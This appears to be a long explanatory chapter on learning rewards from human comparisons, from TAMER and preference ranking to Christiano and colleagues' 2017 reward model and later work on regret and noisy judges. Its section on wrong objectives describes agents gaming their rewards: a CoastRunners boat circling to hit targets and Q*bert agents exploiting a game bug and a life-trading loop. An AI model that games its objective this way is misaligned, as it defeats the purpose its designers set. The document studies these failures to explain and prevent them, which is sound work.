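Ibarz and colleagues called this comparable success, and the table supports this description. The DQN variant won clearly in Breakout and Enduro and lost clearly in Beam Rider, while the order in Q*bert depended on the number of comparisons. These results show that a value-based agent with a replay memory can learn from a reward model. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, such as using one reward model or several, so we can't tell from the table which algorithm is better suited to learned rewards.

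*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) isolated the effect of relabelling old experience with new rewards. It trained simulated robots with soft actor-critic, a method that learns action values from a replay memory, and relabelled all the rewards in that memory after every update of the reward model. On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons, relabelling alone improved performance significantly over leaving the old rewards in place. Stale rewards therefore did hinder learning, as Christiano and colleagues had feared.

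The complete system also made better use of comparisons. On three movement tasks, with a program standing in for human judges, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method with PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Part of PEBBLE's lead came from an initial period in which the agent explored without any reward, which produced more varied behaviour to compare. When Lee and colleagues added this period to the PPO version, it improved on two of the three tasks. A changing reward was thus a sound practical reason to choose policy gradients in 2017, when the alternative was DQN as published, but preference-based training did not require them.

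## When a score is the wrong goal, and early attempts to learn from people

DQN, A3C and PPO all depend on a program that computes a reward after every step. Atari games have one because their makers wrote scoring rules for human players. Most tasks that people want done have no such rule. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be computed from sensor readings, and it isn't clear how anyone would define "well scrambled" in terms of camera pixels and joint angles. A designer can write a simple rule that roughly captures the aim, but a stronger learning algorithm is better at finding ways to score well under the rule without achieving the aim.

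### High scores that missed the point

Most people who play the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

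The post doesn't name the learning algorithm or describe the human players, so the 20% is only a rough figure. The comparison with a normal finish matters more, because it means the agent had not failed to learn. Circling was the better policy for the reward the agent received, and more training would probably just have made it circle more efficiently.

The scoring rule in CoastRunners worked as programmed, but in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes their colours, an agent found a fault in the game itself. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a network nearly identical to DQN's with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that uses neither action values nor policy gradients. In each round it makes 798 copies of the network with random noise added to the weights, plays one game with each, and moves the weights towards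 those of the 50 best. One resulting network completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not advance to the second level, and the platforms blinked while the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out.

The trick worked in only 8 of 30 test games, but the network still averaged 263,242 points, which would be nearly 2,000% on the human-normalised scale. A reader who saw only that percentage would think the network was extraordinarily skilled.

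Another Q\*bert agent lured an enemy to the edge of the pyramid and jumped off. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it earned back the lost life, so the agent repeated the cycle indefinitely. DQN would have had little chance of learning this, because its training program treated a lost life as the end of the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let games continue after a lost life so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives.

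The Q\*bert agent arguably did nothing wrong, since the object of an arcade game is a high score and a human player who found the bug would probably use it. That argument seems weaker for CoastRunners, where OpenAI wanted to measure racing. It fails when a person writes a reward to stand in for something else, as anyone training a cleaning robot would have to.

### Wrong objectives and expensive ones

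Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the CoastRunners post, had helped set out the general problem six months earlier in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and sorts them by where the design goes wrong. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices.

The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. If the reward depends only on moving a box, the robot may knock over a vase in its path, which Amodei and colleagues called a negative side effect. If the reward depends on seeing no mess, the robot may close its eyes, which they called *reward hacking*, another name for reward exploitation. The designer may also know the right objective but be unable to evaluate it often. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but not phones. Its owners can tell it whether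 they have lost anything, but they won't want to answer that question all day. Even with the right objective, the robot may do damage while it learns, for example by trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet. It may also do damage later, when it moves from an office to a factory.

They traced reward hacking to several general causes. One is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Similarly, in CoastRunners, points and progress probably rise together among people trying to win the race, but the link broke when an agent maximised points alone. Laidlaw (2025) still opens *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* with the boat race, and bases his definition on a similar contrast. Within a familiar range of behaviour,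 pursuing the substitute reward seems reasonable, but outside that range the true objective suffers.

Amodei and colleagues argued that the causes of these failures deserve study in their own right because they recur in unrelated fields, rather than being treated as individual designers' mistakes that more careful design would fix. Most of their examples were hypothetical, but they cited a few real ones, including a circuit evolved to keep time that instead became a radio picking up signals from a nearby computer. CoastRunners and Q\*bert strengthened their case, because in both games experienced researchers had adopted a ready-made score without seeing its flaw.

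Some of the simpler remedies proposed would not have helped. Capping the reward, for instance, stops an agent from chasing rare, enormous rewards, but DQN already capped every reward at 1, and a boat that gets 1 for each target would still get the most reward by circling.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments for objectives that are hard to evaluate often, in which an agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps. In a toy example, an Atari agent could ask for its score a few times, such as after an enemy ship blew up, and had to infer the rest. One suggested solution was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever the true reward was missing. A year later, co-author Paul Christiano and his colleagues built a system of this kind for human judgements.

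### Better rewards, demonstrations and judgements

The obvious response to CoastRunners is to write a better reward. Rewarding only a finish in first place would be accurate, but an untrained agent might never finish, and it would then be in the same position as DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. Designers therefore add *shaping rewards* for steps along the way. DeepMind (2020) treats the CoastRunners targets as shaping rewards that changed which policy was best. There is a safe form of shaping, in which the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

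$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ is some measure of progress, such as distance along the course. Without discounting (γ = 1), a boat that gains 10 units of progress and then drifts back loses the same 10, so a full circle earns nothing. But this only protects an objective that the designer has already managed to write down. It is no use for the scrambled egg.

A person who can't describe a task may still be able to do it. In *behavioural cloning*, a network learns from recorded situations to predict what the demonstrator did. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small drone that learned to follow forest trails from video recorded by a hiker's head-mounted cameras. OpenAI pointed out that copying people would have fixed the problem in CoastRunners, because most people try to finish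 the race.

Cloning has trouble with long tasks. A small mistake puts the agent in a situation that the demonstrator never met, where it is likely to make a larger one. A minute of an Atari game takes 900 decisions, and an agent that errs in 1% of its decisions has about one chance in 8,500 of getting through them without an error. Not every error matters, but the agent has many chances to make one that does. A method called DAgger reduces the problem by asking the demonstrator what to do in the situations that the agent actually reaches, so the demonstrator must keep answering as training continues.

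*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains an agent on it. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes the usual early form. A person lists features of a situation, such as a car's speed or whether it has hit a pedestrian, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The program finds the best policy for its current weights, changes the weights so that the demonstration scores higher than every policy found so far, and repeats. Researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to teach a helicopter aerobatics. But each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. DQN needed about a week for one Atari game, so at that rate ten rounds would take more than two months.

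Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon avoided most of this computation in 2016. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and trains the policy, usually with TRPO, to produce behaviour that the classifier labels as the demonstrator's. Because the classifier is updated along with the policy, the policy's reward changes during training, as it did in the 2017 preference experiments.

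All of these methods need someone who can perform the task. Nobody can easily demonstrate how a robot with many joints and an unfamiliar body should walk, and an agent that copies its teacher usually won't surpass that teacher. Judging a performance is less demanding than giving one. Zhang and colleagues compare it to coaching, where a coach can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it.

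Learning from human judgments is difficult because it requires so many of them. A person watching all 38 days of DQN's play in one game at normal speed would need 116 eight-hour days and would have to judge 15 decisions a second.

### Training by approval

Brad Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin avoided long training by giving the human judge a larger role. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes their method, TAMER. A trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval of what it has just done, for example by pressing buttons. The program learns to predict this feedback for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

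TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback on each action, without adding up future rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already considers an action's consequences before judging it. Suppose the program predicts 0.3 for moving a Tetris piece left and 0.2 for moving it right. It moves left, and the trainer responds with −1. The error is −1.3, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the prediction for "left" falls to 0.17. The next time, the program moves right, so the trainer's disapproval has made it explore without any random actions. When the trainer gives no feedback, the program learns nothing from that step, because the trainer may have looked away.

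Knox and Stone (2008) reported in *TAMER* that Tetris agents trained by people cleared more than 50 lines on average by their third game, learning about ten times as fast as the best programs that learned by themselves. The instructions allowed the trainers, some of whom had no background in computer science, about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the experiment. This is good evidence that ordinary people can teach an agent quickly, but it does not show how well the agents could eventually play.

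Feedback also changes as the agent improves, because trainers come to expect more. A move that earned approval in the first game may earn none in the third. James MacGlashan and colleagues responded in 2017 with COACH, a method that treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) that the advantage of a good action shrinks as the policy improves, and that COACH can use feedback in place of the advantage in an actor-critic update.

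### Learning from rankings

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag wanted to train swarms of small robots. Because the goal concerns the whole swarm, a person cannot write a reward for one robot or show it what to do, but can say which of two attempts looked better. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), the robot completes a run, an expert ranks it against earlier runs, and the program fits a utility function to the rankings. The robot then tries variations of its policy, picks one that combines high predicted utility with novelty, and shows it to the expert.

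The program describes a run by grouping the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and recording the fraction of time spent in each. The utility is a weighted sum of these fractions, with weights chosen so that preferred runs score higher. Christiano and colleagues later called the features in this line of work hand-coded, but in the 2011 and 2012 papers the program derived them from the robot's own log. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when it used the expert's rankings directly, without learning a utility.

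In APRIL, the robot chooses more carefully what to show. If $u$ describes a candidate run, $u^*$ the best run so far, and $w$ a set of weights that fits all the answers to date, the value of showing the candidate is

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[\max\left(w \cdot u,\; w \cdot u^*\right)\right]$$

Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible and the best run so far is worth 4 under both. A candidate worth 5 under both has a value of 5. A candidate worth 9 under one and 1 under the other has a value of (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5, because the robot can keep its old best run if the expert dislikes the new one. The robot therefore shows the expert the second candidate. If the expert dislikes it, the robot still learns which weights were wrong.

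Akrour and colleagues tested an approximation of this rule on two small simulated problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing monthly drug doses for a cancer patient. After about 15 comparisons, their method matched inverse reinforcement learning, which had received a complete expert demonstration at the start.

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, Oregon State University, 2012) describes a method in which an expert compares pairs of short clips that start from the same state, instead of whole runs. The program keeps a probability distribution over policies rather than learning a reward. It assumes that the expert prefers the clip closer to what the target policy would have done, with some errors. At the noise level used in the paper, the expert should choose a clip that is one unit closer 84% of the time,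 and one that is two units closer 98% of the time. On the hill-climbing car task, 50 comparisons selected to be informative did as well as more than 500 random ones, but selecting comparisons this way made little difference on the bicycle-balancing task.

| Method | Judge | What the judge saw | What the program learned | Largest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | people | the agent's latest actions | expected approval of each action | Tetris |
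| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | a program | whole runs, 2,000 steps in the maze | a utility for whole runs | two robots with eight distance sensors each |
| APRIL | a program | whole runs, up to 1,000 steps | a utility for whole runs | drug dosing, policy with 397 weights |
| Wilson and colleagues | a program | pairs of clips, 10 to 300 steps | likely policies | bicycle, policy with 100 weights |

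The judges in the ranking experiments were programs that applied a fixed rule, so the small numbers of comparisons needed are best cases. Wilson and colleagues' judge even made the kind of errors that the learning program was designed to handle. Akrour and colleagues later tried their approach with a human expert and a real robot, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*.

### Why these methods did not reach Atari

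DQN's network has about 1.7 million weights, thousands of times more than any policy in the ranking experiments. Wilson and colleagues' program evaluates each candidate policy in its search by simulating it from the start of every pair the expert has judged. The Atari emulator's saved states would allow such simulations, but a large network would require too many of them to be practical.

The way these programs described the world was a more basic obstacle. TAMER's linear model and Wilson and colleagues' policies used features that a person had supplied. Akrour and colleagues' program formed its own clusters, but it started a new one whenever any single reading differed by more than 0.45 from the nearest existing cluster. On an Atari screen with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, moving Pong's ball by its own width turns a few dark pixels bright, so nearly every arrangement of ball and paddles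 would form its own cluster. What the program learned about one arrangement would not carry over to the next.

Whole runs also take too long to watch. If an Atari game lasts five minutes, watching 1,000 new games takes 83 hours, and each game yields only a judgement that it was better or worse than another. Akrour and colleagues recognised that an expert may like or dislike just one part of a run, and suggested that future work learn from fragments.

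Button presses are quicker but hard to match to the right action. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, assumed that a trainer reacts between 0.2 and 4 seconds after the behaviour being judged. At DQN's 15 decisions a second, a press could refer to any of 57 decisions.

*Deep TAMER* appeared in September 2017, three months after Christiano and colleagues' paper. Warnell and colleagues kept the button presses but replaced the supplied features with a convolutional network, which they first trained to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers. They also stored the feedback and reused it, much as DQN reuses experience. With 15 minutes of feedback, their agent learned to play Atari Bowling better than its trainers, while deep reinforcement learning programs trained for days had scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270. For this game, then, the main barrier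 had been the lack of learned features, and a trainer's slow reactions did not prevent the agent from learning.

The method was tested only on Bowling, which suits it because each throw is short and its result follows almost at once. Compressing screens in advance, as Lange and Riedmiller had done, could also lose details as small as Pong's ball. A trainer who must respond to the agent as it plays can supply minutes or hours of feedback, but not the weeks of experience Atari agents usually learned from.

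## Learning a reward from comparisons of video clips

Christiano and colleagues had people compare recorded clips of one to two seconds, so no one had to judge the agent's play live. A neural network learned from their choices to predict reward, and the agent trained on the predictions. An Atari agent could play for 50 million steps, as DQN had, with a few hours of human work.

Three processes run at the same time:

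1. The agent plays, and a policy-gradient method (A2C for Atari, TRPO for simulated robots) adjusts its policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips out of the agent's play and sends them to a human judge.
3. Another program fits the reward model, which the 2017 paper calls a reward predictor, to the answers.

The agent then uses the updated reward model. The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps playing while a judge thinks or takes a break. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, reports that a judge has to review around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. The share was higher in the Atari runs with 5,500 comparisons. Each comparison used two 25-step clips, so the clips contained 275,000 steps in total, or about 0.55% of the 50 million training steps.

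### From answers to rewards

The judge sees two clips side by side and picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers and counts a tie as half a vote for each clip. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people were much more consistent when comparing clips.

To turn answers into rewards, they assumed that the judge is more likely to choose the clip whose rewards add up to more. Let $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ be the sums of the reward model's outputs over the two clips. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the first clip is

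$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to derive scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work in much the same way. A lead of 400 Elo points gives odds of ten to one, as does a lead of 2.3 in summed reward.

Suppose the sums are 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The formula gives $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$ = 7.39/10.11, or a 73% chance that the judge picks the first clip. A judge may press the wrong key even when one clip is much better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50% = 71%.

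Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the loss

$$-\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

summed over all the comparisons. If the judge picked the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0, and after a tie both are ½. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the judge picks the first clip and 1.23 if the judge picks the second. The allowance for random answers limits the damage from a slip. If the sums differ by 10 and the judge picks the wrong clip, the loss is 3.0 with the allowance and 10.0 without it, so without it the program would distort the model much more to explain one mistaken key press.

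A judge's answer applies to a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step. Suppose a judge prefers a Pong clip in which the ball gets past the opponent. The update raises the predicted reward of all 25 steps in that clip, including those where the ball was still crossing the court, and lowers the predicted reward of all 25 in the other clip. But a ball crossing the court appears in rejected clips about as often as in preferred ones, so the increases and decreases roughly cancel over many comparisons. A ball behind the opponent's paddle appears mostly in preferred clips, so its predicted reward keeps rising.

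### What the answers cannot determine

Adding 5 to the predicted reward of every step raises the sum for each 25-step clip by 125. The difference between the two sums stays the same, and so does every predicted probability. Comparisons therefore can't determine whether an uneventful step is worth 0 or 5, no matter how many are collected.

This does no harm if play never ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra 5 adds 500 to every return. But the shift can ruin a task that the agent can end. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 for each step it takes to reach a goal. If the reward model's outputs are all higher by 2, the agent gains 1 for each step instead, and the best policy is to stay away from the goal. In the paper's experiments with tasks of varying length, the standard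 formula performed very poorly without a workaround.

The judges' answers carry some information about the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward turns a difference of 1 between two clips into a difference of 2, and raises the chance that a judge prefers the higher-reward clip from 73% to 88%. But that scale reflects how reliably the judges choose, not what size of reward suits the agent's learning algorithm. A2C balances rewards against a fixed entropy bonus, which has little effect if the rewards are too large. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 0.05 for Atari and 1 for the robots. With 0.05, they could keep the A2C settings that worked with real game scores.

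### The Atari reward model

The reward model receives exactly what the policy receives, a stack of four 84-by-84-pixel images. It is a much smaller network.

| | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | four stacked images | the same four images |
| Convolutional layers | three, with 32, 64 and 64 filters | four, with 16 filters each |
| Fully connected layer | 512 units | 64 units |
| Output | action probabilities and a state value | one number, the reward |
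| Learns from | 50 million steps of play | up to 5,500 human comparisons |

The reward model has about 65,000 weights if its convolutional layers add no padding at the edges of the image, compared with 1.7 million in the 2015 DQN. That is still many more than the number of labeled comparisons used to train it.

The reward model has the same input as the policy, so the reward can't depend on any other information. In Atari, the reward depends only on the images, not on the agent's action. The four images in each stack cover about a fifth of a second, while the judge watches a 1.7-second clip. If a judge dislikes a clip because the paddle jitters throughout, the model can only give a lower reward to the individual stacks that show the jitter. Christiano and colleagues noted that a recurrent network could base the reward on a longer history.

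### Making a few thousand answers go far

The program processes about one answer for every ten steps the agent takes, so it goes through its stored answers well over a thousand times in a run, and a network could memorise them. Christiano and colleagues held out 1/e of the answers, about 37%, to test the model on comparisons it had not trained on. They also used regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and adjusted its strength to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests memorising, and a lower one suggests that the penalty is keeping the model from learning what it could. The Atari model also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

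The researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. The samples were drawn with replacement, so some answers appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. The program rescaled each model's output separately and gave the agent the average as its reward.

The program also used the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show the judge. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed from the agent's latest play, had each model predict the judge's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models put the chance that the judge prefers the first clip at 90%, 50% and 10%, at least two of them are badly wrong, and the judge's answer will help to correct them. If all three put it at 50%, they rate the clips about equally good, and the program skips the pair.

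This method finds pairs that the models disagree about, which are not always the pairs whose answers would help the agent most. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They would have preferred to estimate in advance how much each answer would help, as the APRIL robots did. That is easier when the reward is a weighted sum of a few supplied features, as in *CRED* (2026). *CRED* picks the comparisons expected to yield the most information, and it also varies the robot's surroundings because some preferences never show in a given setting.

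The timing of the comparisons was a compromise, because the agent needs a reasonable reward model from the start but later reaches situations that no early clip contains. For Atari, the program collected 500 comparisons of random play and trained the reward model on them before the agent began to learn, so that it would not settle into a bad policy by following an untrained model. The rate of new comparisons then fell to half its initial level after 5 million frames, a third after 10 million and a sixth after 25 million. With human judges, this schedule was only approximate because the contractors worked at uneven rates.

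For the same reason, the Atari program trained only on the most recent 3,000 answers. Otherwise, early answers about an incompetent player would have outweighed newer ones for much of the run. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, none of the original 500 were still in use.

### What the agent and the judges knew

Atari games show the score on the screen, so a network could learn the reward by reading the score. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven games, as well as the enemy ship count in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro.

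The researchers also hid the ends of games from the agent. If predicted rewards are mostly positive, an agent that knows when its game is over will learn to stay alive, even if no judge has ever rewarded survival. The emulator still restarted after a lost game, but the agent received no signal of this and experienced one continuous game. This also removed the problem of the undetermined constant. In the robot tasks, an episode normally ended when the robot fell over. The researchers replaced this rule with a penalty that the agent had to learn about through comparisons. They also removed the robots' usual penalty for using too much force, because force can't be seen in a video.

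In some runs, a program that read the true score replaced the judge. It always chose the clip with more reward and declared a tie when the rewards were equal, which was fairly common in games where points are rare. In most games, it also counted the end of the game as a loss of reward.

The human judges were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They took three to five seconds on an average comparison. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. This preparation matters because the agent's performance is only as good as the judge's sense of correct behaviour, as OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) acknowledges.

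The written instructions asked the people comparing clips to choose the one "in which better things happen". They were to judge only what the clip showed and ignore how the agent got into that situation, such as whether it had more lives left or had reached a later level. This was necessary because the two clips almost never started from the same position, whereas Wilson and colleagues' clips always did. A clip that showed the agent dying was "definitely bad", but one that began after its death counted as average play.

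Judges also received guidance for each task. In Seaquest, they were to favour shooting fish and picking up divers, and to mark down running out of air. In one robot task, an arm had to keep its tip close to a red dot, and judges were told to prefer staying at a medium distance to being near for a while and then far. A summed reward can represent that preference if the penalty grows faster than the distance. For example, if the penalty is the distance squared, one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 give a total penalty of 4, while two steps at distance 1 give a total of 2.

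The researchers set the goals of these tasks and wrote a short description for the judges to apply. Writing that description is still much easier than writing a reward function over pixels.

### Whether people judge by summed reward

Knox and colleagues doubted that people compare clips by adding up the rewards in them. In one of their examples, a vehicle receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. In one two-step clip it drives towards the goal, and in another it drives away. Both sums are −2, so the standard formula predicts a tie, but most people would prefer the first clip. In another example, a car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before the crash, while a second car escapes a crash with a scrape. The formula favours the first clip because only the second car has lost any reward so far.

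They proposed that people respond to *regret*, which measures how far the agent's choices fell short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[\, V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \,\right]$$

Here $Q^*$ is the action value, and $V^*(s)$ is the return from state $s$ under the best possible policy. The preference formula is the same, except that it compares regrets, and a clip with lower regret is more likely to be preferred. Driving two steps away from the goal wastes four steps, two out and two back, so its regret is 4. Driving towards the goal has a regret of 0, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers it is 98%.

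To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, explaining its rewards as sums of money, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The typical probability assigned to the answer a person chose was therefore 57% with regret, 54% with summed reward and 50% with guessing. Regret fits better than summed reward, but neither formula predicts individual answers well.

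With training sets of about 90 comparisons or fewer, the regret formula produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward formula. With about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the summed-reward formula's results. Without that batch, the summed-reward formula did worse than random driving.

Regret also captures information about risk that summed rewards can miss. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chance. The gamble is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the prize is 9, the gamble averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. A judge who always picks the outcome with more reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so a reward model can't learn from these answers which action is better. With summed rewards, the model can learn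 this only if the judge makes occasional mistakes, and makes more of them when the outcomes are close.

Regret is hard to compute because it depends on the best policy for the reward that the model is still learning. In principle, the program must solve the whole reinforcement learning problem again each time the reward changes. Knox and colleagues could approximate this on a small grid, but it would be far too slow for Atari with an algorithm that takes a day to train.

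The mistake may also be less harmful than it looks. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) takes up the case in which judges respond to regret while the algorithm assumes summed reward. The two formulas have the same form, so what the algorithm learns and treats as reward is then the advantage under the best policy. In a game without randomness, this equals

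$$r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

which is the true reward plus a shaping term of the safe kind, with $V^*$ as the measure of progress. An agent that maximises it should arrive at the same best policy, and probably sooner, because it gets credit for every step in the right direction. The 2017 judges behaved somewhat like this in Enduro, where they tended to favour any progress towards overtaking a car. The argument assumes that the reward model fits the answers perfectly, and the undetermined constant can still cause trouble if games end.

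How people judge also depends on what they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game again and varied the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on the fit to regret, but with only nine people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities was more effective at moving their answers towards it. But in a new game, the answers of people who had learned to calculate regret fitted regret no better than those of untrained people, perhaps because the calculation had tired them. Untrained people's answers in that game were already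 closer to regret than trained people's answers were to summed reward.

The contractors in 2017 had instructions to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only what the clip shows. These instructions resemble the question about immediate outcomes, and they probably led the contractors to judge clips more in the way the algorithm's formula assumed. The formula is therefore easier to defend for those experiments than for a judge who receives no instructions.

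In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) proposed a compromise between the two formulas. They assume that a judge adds up the rewards in the clip, then adds a guess at how well the current agent will do afterwards. Unlike regret, this doesn't require the judge to know the best way to play. The guess may be wrong, but discounting shrinks its error more in longer clips. With a 25-step clip and γ = 0.99, the error keeps 79% of its size. But longer clips mean fewer comparisons for the same viewing time. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best clip length rose with total viewing time, as their analysis predicted.

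Their algorithm has no reward model and uses the comparisons to update the policy directly. This requires an estimate of how strongly judges prefer one clip to the other, so in the robot tests a program judged each pair 50 times. At that rate, the 5,500 human answers of 2017 would have covered 110 pairs. The program also followed the proposed formula exactly, so the results don't show whether people follow it.

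Another way to avoid the problem is to compare complete runs, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does. If two runs start in the same state, both reach an end, and neither involves randomness, ranking them by summed reward or by regret always gives the same result. As with the earlier ranking methods, the drawback is the time it takes to watch whole games.

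### Judges who err or disagree

The 10% allowance for random answers is the same for every judge and comparison. Half of the random answers will be right by chance, so in clear cases it amounts to a 5% error rate. Higher error rates can be very damaging. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to press a button and deliberately reversed some of the answers. An existing preference-based method succeeded in 16% of attempts when 10% of the answers were reversed, and in 2.3% when 15% were reversed. Their preference formula has no allowance for random answers, which may have made the results worse. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a way to estimate each rater's competence instead of fixing an error rate in advance, though only for simple problems in which the program repeatedly chooses from a list of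 options.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that if people usually prefer clip A to B and B to C, they usually prefer A to C. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows how this can fail even when every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three clips A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No assignment of rewards can reproduce these majority preferences. The best fit gives all three clips the same reward, so the model predicts a tie for every pair, although no judge rated any two clips as equal.

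One person's choices can also form a circle if different features decide different comparisons. In Seaquest, a judge might go by fish shot in one pair and by remaining air in the next. In some runs, Christiano and colleagues had several contractors label the clips, and they listed inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason human answers were often less useful than the program's.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't necessarily reveal disagreement among the judges. If half the judges always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, the pooled answers look the same as if every judge had chosen at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the different groups of judges, and that rankings of three or more items are needed.

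Some newer models can represent circular preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that gives each item a vector, a short list of numbers, in place of a single reward. The three clips can be pictured as points spaced evenly around a circle, with each clip preferred to the next one clockwise. A standard agent has nothing to maximise here, because no clip is best. Such methods instead look for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons. In the example, that policy produces each clip a third of the time. This may be reasonable for a program that writes many answers for many people, but it makes little sense for an agent playing a single game of Seaquest.

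Assuming a single reward was probably reasonable for these games, because the researchers had told all the judges what counted as good play, and the judges had little reason to disagree about whether, for example, getting shot is bad. The assumption is much less safe when the model is supposed to learn the judges' own values.

### Adding comparisons to an existing reward

Christiano and colleagues hid the score completely because they wanted to know whether comparisons were enough. In practice, a designer often has a rough reward that is partly right. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the two together:

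$$r = r_{\text{env}} + \lambda\, \hat r_{\text{human}}$$

The first term is the task's own reward, the second comes from human preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. Someone has to choose λ, and a poor choice could let either term dominate.

Cao and colleagues treat the existing reward as a first guess. They add a learned correction to it and fit the sum to the comparisons, so the correction only has to account for the guess's errors. The guess can be a hand-written rule, a function written by a language model, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. In the button-pressing task with 10% of answers reversed, starting from a hand-written rule raised the success rate from 16% to 98.8%. With 15% reversed, it raised the rate from 2.3% to 46%. On one task the method succeeded even when they reversed the sign of the guess, because the correction takes the guess as an input and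 can learn to invert it.

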